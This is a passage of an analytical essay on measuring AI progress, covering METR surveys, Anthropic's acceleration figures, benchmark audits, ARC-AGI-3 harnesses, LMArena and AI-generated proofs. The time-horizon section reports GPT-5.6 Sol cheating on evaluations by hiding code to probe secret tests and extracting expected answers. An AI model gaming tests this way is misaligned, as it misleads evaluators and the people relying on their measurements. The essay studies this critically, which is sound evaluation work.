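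Some of the extra work also falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than the gains. Growth rates alone can't show whether the teams lost more than they gained, because a large percentage increase in a small number of bugs may add little work. But they do suggest that developers who judge their gains by how fast they feel overlook some of the extra work.

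### What 349 technical workers reported

With this distinction in mind, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, AI researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked them one question about speed and three that measured, in different ways, how much more value they produced with AI. For one of those three, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

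The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected the answers for speed to be higher than those for value, but was surprised that the gap was not larger. METR had also designed two of the value questions so that the answer to one should be roughly the inverse of the answer to the other, but the responses departed noticeably from that pattern.

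The respondents' median estimate of the value was 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. March 2025 falls within the period of the first trial, in which developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, making them about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76). They were in fact slower. The survey respondents were different people and were estimating value, so they were not making exactly the same mistake, but the similarity is a reason for caution.

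Self-reports could be better evidence about trends than about levels. If everyone overstated the value of AI by the same factor in both years, the error would cancel out, and a rise from 1.3 to 2 would still mean that AI had become about 1.5 times as helpful. But the respondents gave both estimates in 2026, and people who are impressed by their current tools may remember the old ones as worse than they were. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their estimates for a given year made at the time with those made later. Even an accurate trend would be a trend in productivity, which also reflects the respondents' growing skill.

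METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They know about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the usual optimism. They may instead have corrected too much, or their work may benefit less from AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey did not measure anyone's real gains, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

METR came closest to checking the answers when it looked into seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit what it knew of current agents. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that this had increased output more than value. It had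 too little information about the remaining two. Public work may not show improvements that a company keeps private, and seven extreme answers are weak evidence about the median response.

The survey may not represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire, but METR paid about 70% of participants, which probably attracted some without strong views.

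### Judging a newer model against an older one

The trials and the survey compare working with AI to working without it, and participants knew which they were doing. A trial comparing two models could keep users from knowing which one they had. A colleague could connect the same harness to the older or the newer model at random, hide the model's name and ask the user to work as usual. A user who expected the newer model to be better would then be unable to favour it.

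Such a trial should also lose fewer participants than METR's did, since nobody would have to give up AI. After each task, the user could guess which model they had used. A user guessing at random on 20 tasks would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that they could tell the models apart.

The trial would not show that the newer model was more capable. Users might recognise that model by its tone or the length of its answers, as the contests between a terse GPT-5.1 and a wordier rival suggest. The trial would therefore also need a rule for judging the work, and someone who didn't know which model had produced the work would have to apply it.

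### AI companies' figures about themselves

AI companies have much better records of their own work than any individual user, but outsiders can see even less of them. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The figures are private evidence on a larger scale, and Anthropic's own vary widely:

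| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 4 times | Staff's median estimate of the increase in their output |
| April 2026 | "Well short of" 2 times | The effect of AI on the overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress |
| April–June 2026 | 8 times | Code that contributors added per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| August 2026 | 26% | The share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |

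The first figure is a self-report. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The April figure comes from the Mythos Preview system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has not published the method behind that figure.

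These figures can all be true, because they measure different things. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR whose colleagues do not all agree with him, showed how an eightfold increase in code might lead to a much smaller increase in progress. He assumed that researchers had spent half of their time coding before AI, and used a standard economic formula in which their output is:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

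If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's proposal that the pace of AI progress is proportional to (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With the same computing power, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would raise the pace by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. To double the pace, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

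The count of lines of code is the weakest input, because models may write more lines than a person would for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI. If Kwa corrects for a central estimate of 1.8 and assumes that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the gain in researchers' productivity falls to about 2 times, though his best guess is 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the estimate by checking how much of the new code is useful, but outsiders have only the total.

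### Claude's rating of Claude's work

The 26% comes from an index that Anthropic published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains the underlying scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

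According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Anthropic then used Claude to examine how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model to assign the ratings.

Using a version of Claude to evaluate Claude's contribution is more systematic than asking staff how productive they feel, and other companies could copy the method. But the evaluator may have the same blind spots as the product. For example, it might credit Claude with a decision that an engineer made in a conversation and never wrote down. Outsiders can't test for this without the records and a set of human ratings.

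The large rise could also overstate how much changed. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them to level 4. Because the tasks come from July 2026, they will include work that people took on only because it took little effort with Claude, like METR's Cadillac tasks.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and that work now took no time while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work it leads. The index is therefore compatible with the system card's statement in April that progress was well short of double its former pace.

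### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then published an outside check in November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material available to METR included interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

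The blogger thezvi reports METR's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for, say, 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6. The doubled pace could therefore be consistent with the April system card, which had ruled out a doubling due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR still thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

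Readers can check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

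An outsider therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, but has better reasons to trust it than to trust a company's account of itself. METR reached its conclusions independently and said where Anthropic had removed evidence. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, which gives the finding extra weight. The finding also roughly agrees with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. However, both estimates rely on Anthropic's internal data, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

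Based only on the models that anyone can use, thezvi writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The continuing acceleration appears only when models that Anthropic had not released are included, so an outsider could have missed it even after carefully testing every public model.

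## Public benchmarks and blind votes

Independent organisations run benchmarks on models that are on sale, so outsiders can compare these models without relying on the companies' internal records. The maker of a benchmark can publish the tasks, the scoring rule, the settings for each run and the results. With all of these, anyone can in principle repeat the test, though it may cost too much. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

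Even when a benchmark is public, an outsider has to trust that the company didn't train the model on the tasks, that the tester reported every run and not just the best one, and that the tested model is the one customers get. The score may also be wrong because the scoring rule rejects good work or accepts bad work.

### Published tasks and secret ones

Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, can be accidental, as it may be with Willison's pelicans. Benchmark makers can add a unique piece of text, called a canary string, to their files so that companies can find the files and leave them out of the training data. This only works if companies look for the string, and it can't catch copies posted without it.

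A held-out test set, which its maker keeps secret, is harder to contaminate, but outsiders have to trust that the tasks make sense and the scoring is fair. The secrecy is also incomplete, because the maker, like Kagi, usually has to send the tasks to the company whose model it is testing. For this reason, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, calls its main test set "Semi-Private". METR requires the services that run open models on its private tasks to retain no data, but outsiders can't check that they comply.

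Many benchmark makers publish some tasks and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the published tasks, it may have trained on them, or they may be easier. Cryptography can be used to prove a score without revealing the test, but it can't show that the tasks were any good.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

From August 2024, companies widely used SWE-bench Verified to report how well their models could program. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the developers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The model passes if its fix satisfies tests that it can't see. OpenAI compiled the benchmark by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and discarding the faulty ones.

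In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

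In 35.5% of the audited problems, a fix could pass the tests only if it was written in one particular way. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

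The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, so if no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so progress on the benchmark may have slowed because models were running out of problems they could pass.

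OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a setting that the tests required but that was missing from the problem description, along with the software version that introduced it. The model could have learned both details from the project's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the score would be inflated either way.

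OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns to check whether they had memorized it. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so another AI model checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification code. OpenAI published examples of the prompts but not how many points each model gained from memorization, so outsiders can tell that the scores are unreliable but can't correct them.

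The audit casts less doubt on the much larger rise Lovely cited, from 4.4% to about 72% on the same family of tests. Faulty tests lower scores, and contamination would have had to add tens of points to produce most of that rise.

Because the tests were public, anyone could have found the faulty ones, but models could also learn from the published problems. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later post, OpenAI reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The post also described a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The 57-point rise is probably too large to come entirely from faults in the test, but outsiders need such audits to judge how much of it is real.

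### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to work out the rules and goal of a simple game without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
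| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

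OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. Changing those two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but it uses the changed settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the higher figure is closer to what its customers get.

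News coverage then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that same harness, Astra's gain over Sol was about 55 points, and changing the harness added the other 37.

A gain of 55 points in a few months is still very large, but some of it may reflect better note-taking rather than better puzzle-solving. Sol's results suggest that it failed partly because it kept forgetting what it had learned, and ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact. Someone who used both models in Codex, which preserved their reasoning anyway, might have seen a smaller improvement.

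Even the human score depends on the measure. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48%. Both can be true because a game counts as solvable if some people can finish it, while the average includes people who gave up or took many unnecessary steps.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes both harnesses. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test what each model can do with its own company's tools. Either harness can be used to measure a trend, as long as both models being compared use the same one.

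### Time horizons and cheating

Percentage scores on a puzzle game are hard to relate to anyone's job. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

METR hires skilled people to do most of its tasks and times the successful attempts. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

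P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to finish the task, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's measure, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes as based on the longest task a model can complete. But among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third, succeeded every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One daily user could therefore see GPT-5 always succeed while another, with jobs of the same length, sees it always fail, and neither experience would contradict METR's measurement.

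METR publishes its results and analysis code, so outsiders can fit the curve again themselves. They still depend on METR's decision about which attempts to count. This made an enormous difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release that June:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
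| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

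However METR counts these attempts, it can't determine whether Sol would have solved the tasks honestly. Counting them as failures or as successes assumes an answer. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR could learn more by repairing the faults and running those tasks again.

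The choice also affects whether Sol looks like progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. A horizon of more than 270 hours would probably put it far ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but the conclusion can't count as new evidence for the trend because it relies partly on that trend.

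OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review concerned only confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on such information.

### Why scores don't give a single rate of progress

Suppose a model's underlying ability rises by the same amount every year, and its score on a benchmark follows the usual S-shaped curve. Its scores in successive years might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. Progress seems to accelerate and then slow down, although ability has risen steadily.

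Epoch AI tries to get around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, choosing the values that best fit the published scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI set the index's scale by fixing the values of two models, so a point is an arbitrary unit, like a degree of temperature. A 10-point gap between two models shows how differently they should score on the benchmarks, but not how much more useful one of them is.

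The index has risen roughly in a straight line in recent years, while time horizons have grown exponentially. These trends sound incompatible, but METR's curve can also be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln h − ln t)))

This has the same form as Epoch AI's formula, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. Although the two measures use different tasks, the same progress can look steady when plotted as ability and explosive when plotted as the horizon.

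The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the newest figures for Epoch AI's index, which has risen 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch AI and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's internal version. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At 14 points a year, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.7 points on the index. After two years at these rates, the index would be 28 points higher and the horizon 64 times as long.

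Someone who says that progress is accelerating should therefore state the unit. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months grows by seven hours in the first year and by 56 in the second. Measured in hours, progress has accelerated eightfold, but the doubling time hasn't changed. METR's finding about Anthropic, by contrast, was a change of pace on the index's own scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

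The choice of tasks can also change the measured trend. METR (2026) enlarged its pool of tasks in January, and its horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold at the old rate and 17-fold at the new one.

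By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks, with estimated human completion times, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement, a difference that a single trend line would hide. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

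### Blind votes

Judgement is hard to score automatically, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, collects such preferences from the public. Visitors type any prompt and see answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the models' names only after visitors vote for the better answer.

Blind voting is vibe-testing on a large scale, without two of its problems. Voters can't favour a model because of its name, and the results include votes from people who would never have posted about a new model.

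LMArena converts the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 50-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)), or about 57%. A model can therefore be clearly ahead on the leaderboard and still lose about 43 votes out of 100, so someone who compares the two models on a few prompts could easily prefer the lower-rated one. Detecting a 50-point lead four times out of five takes about 380 votes between the two models, and detecting a 10-point lead as reliably takes about 9,500.

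The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should beat C about 64% of the time. This lets the site compare a new model with one that its maker has withdrawn, but it assumes that voters' preferences are consistent and that later voters want roughly what earlier voters wanted. Prompts and standards change as models improve, so ratings are better evidence about models that competed in the same months.

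An average can also hide disagreement between groups of voters. In the experiment with simulated users, beginners and advanced developers strongly preferred different models on the original prompts. A site with equal numbers of voters from each group would report that GPT-5.1 won 48.5% of the votes against GPT-4o, and readers might conclude that the models were about equally good.

### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

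In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had taken second place on LMArena. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the version Meta released for download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could read the answers. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

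Later that month, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that LMArena's rules favoured a few large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 models with downloadable weights got less than 30% combined.

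When a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, luck inflates that score. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions and each gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Chance gives each rating a standard error of about six points, and on average the luckiest version will look about 13 points better than it is. Those 13 points correspond to only a couple of extra wins in 100 contests, and a new set of votes after the release would remove them. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a drop from second place to 32nd.

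Differences between the versions matter more. If some versions give long, cheerful answers and voters like those answers, a company can find the most popular style by testing enough versions. New votes wouldn't remove this advantage, because voters really do prefer that version. But the higher rating would be weak evidence that the model was better at difficult work.

Training on data from the contests can also improve a model's results. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on various mixtures of data and measured its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts designed to resemble LMArena's. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when LMArena data made up 70% of the mixture. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and is not the leaderboard itself. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but the result still shows that a company can train a model to suit a particular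 set of questions.

LMArena also replied that it had published in 2024 its policy on testing unreleased models, and that every company could submit as many as it liked. This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of unfairness, since a large company can afford to build many more versions than a university.

LMArena kept private testing after the dispute, but it tightened its rules so that a company could not present a special version as the released model. By default, it also estimates how much voters favour longer answers and more headings, lists and bold text, and removes that effect from its ratings. Flattery and false confidence are harder to correct for because they are hard to count.

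### Scores and daily use

Benchmarks are easier to repeat than daily use, because testers can keep the tasks, the harness and the old results. METR runs each task several times, so it can also tell a lucky success from a reliable one. LMArena voters can't repeat a vote, because they have already seen the answers, but chance errors shrink as votes accumulate. Most daily users have neither fixed tasks nor thousands of votes.

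Daily users know much more about their own work, and scores can be a poor guide to it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By METR's definition, the 50% horizon on this work would be roughly two or three hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 11.3 hours.

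In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses evidence of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right about the overstatement. METR itself says that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. His argument that the gap is growing is weaker, because OpenAI warned that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, as *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports. If the staff moved on to harder tasks, the success rate would understate the models' progress, just as a daily user's impressions can.

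One programmer's private jobs are harder to game than a famous benchmark, because companies have a strong incentive to do well on the benchmark and none to train for those jobs. But a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also take shortcuts at work. METR searches the attempts for cheating, and several people examine the suspicious ones. A daily user who only checks that the finished program runs could count the same shortcut as a success.

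## Demonstrations and finished work

A demonstration is an example of a model's work, such as an app or a mathematical proof, chosen to persuade others of what the model can do. It usually leaves out the model's failures, which a benchmark score would count. If the example is genuine, it proves that the model produced that result at least once, under conditions the viewer may not know.

A single proof of an open conjecture by a language model refutes the claim that no language model could produce one. But viewers often want to know the model's success rate, or how much better it is than the last model, and one success is little evidence of either.

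### One success in how many attempts

Suppose a system succeeds in 5% of attempts at some task. If a company makes 60 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A company can run an AI system many times and show only a successful attempt. If the system succeeds 1% of the time, 300 attempts give it about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the company would have three successes to choose from on average. A company with a weaker model and a larger budget could therefore produce the same demonstration as one with a stronger model.

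Under Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence from a successful demonstration depends on how many attempts the company made. Suppose a viewer is unsure whether a model succeeds 50% of the time or 5%. If the company made one attempt and it worked, the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate is 10. If the company made 60 attempts and would have shown a success from any of them, the ratio is only about 1.05, so the viewer learns almost nothing from the demonstration.

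People who use a model for work also care about reliability, which demonstrations don't show. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that in tests he ran with colleagues at Princeton, newer models got many more tasks right but were not much more consistent when they repeated the same task. Demonstrations could therefore improve faster than models' performance in everyday work.

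A company can also choose which tasks to report. By August 2026, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs by an early version of GPT-6 Astra for problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted OpenAI as putting the total cost at roughly $2,000, while Willison took this to be the cost of each problem. If each attempted problem cost $2,000 and the model solved one in 20, each solution would cost $40,000, including the failed attempts.

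To judge a demonstration, a viewer needs to know:

- how many attempts the company made, both at this task and at others it might have shown instead
- what people contributed, including the choice of problem, hints and editing
- what the work cost, including the failed attempts
- whether the answer already existed somewhere the model could find it.

### The Erdős problems that GPT-5 looked up

OpenAI's own staff overlooked the last of these points in October 2025. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left a large collection of conjectures, many still unsolved. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

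Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, objected at once. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found published papers that he missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake.

Someone who checked only the mathematics might have found nothing wrong, because the false part of the claim was about where the solutions came from. Finding a forgotten paper is still useful. The mathematician Terence Tao thought speeding up work such as literature searches was the most immediate use of AI in his field. But anyone who believed the post would have credited GPT-5 with original research and then underestimated how much later models improved.

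Mathematicians became more careful to distinguish cases where AI had made progress by itself from those where it had found earlier work. In January 2026, Storyboard18 reported that independent assessments of recently solved Erdős problems made this distinction. Later that year, an OpenAI model resolved an open Erdős problem that was about 80 years old. *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of AI, quotes an expert who said that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of this one.

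### What a formal proof can show

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The company sorted them into 372 families, each of which could include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Many came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

To use Lean, someone writes a precise statement of the theorem and its proof in code. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already checked. Anyone with the files can repeat the check without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI. Few other claims about an unreleased model are this easy for an outsider to verify.

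However, Lean checks a proof only against the statement in the code, which may differ from the one people care about. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. In code, this becomes "for every number n, there is such a p greater than n". If the programmer leaves out the condition "greater than n", p = 3 works every time, and Lean will accept a very short proof of what looks like a famous conjecture. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, relies on human reviewers to catch such mistakes.

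Someone also has to compare the code with the written proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, a mathematician who trusted the paper because a computer had checked it would have been relying on a check of a different argument.

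A result can pass a formal check before anyone understands it. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had solved the first half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The company convened a committee of five outside physicists. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee confirmed in November that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and published all million or so lines of it. The committee did not publish the 1,147-page written proof, which it said it did not claim to fully understand.

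### What mathematicians have found so far

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI said it found the mistakes in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other coverage credits outside experts.

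The withdrawal rate, three of 722 papers or about 0.4%, is a poor measure of how many of the papers are wrong. In late November, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Many of the rest may have gone uncorrected because nobody has read them closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones.

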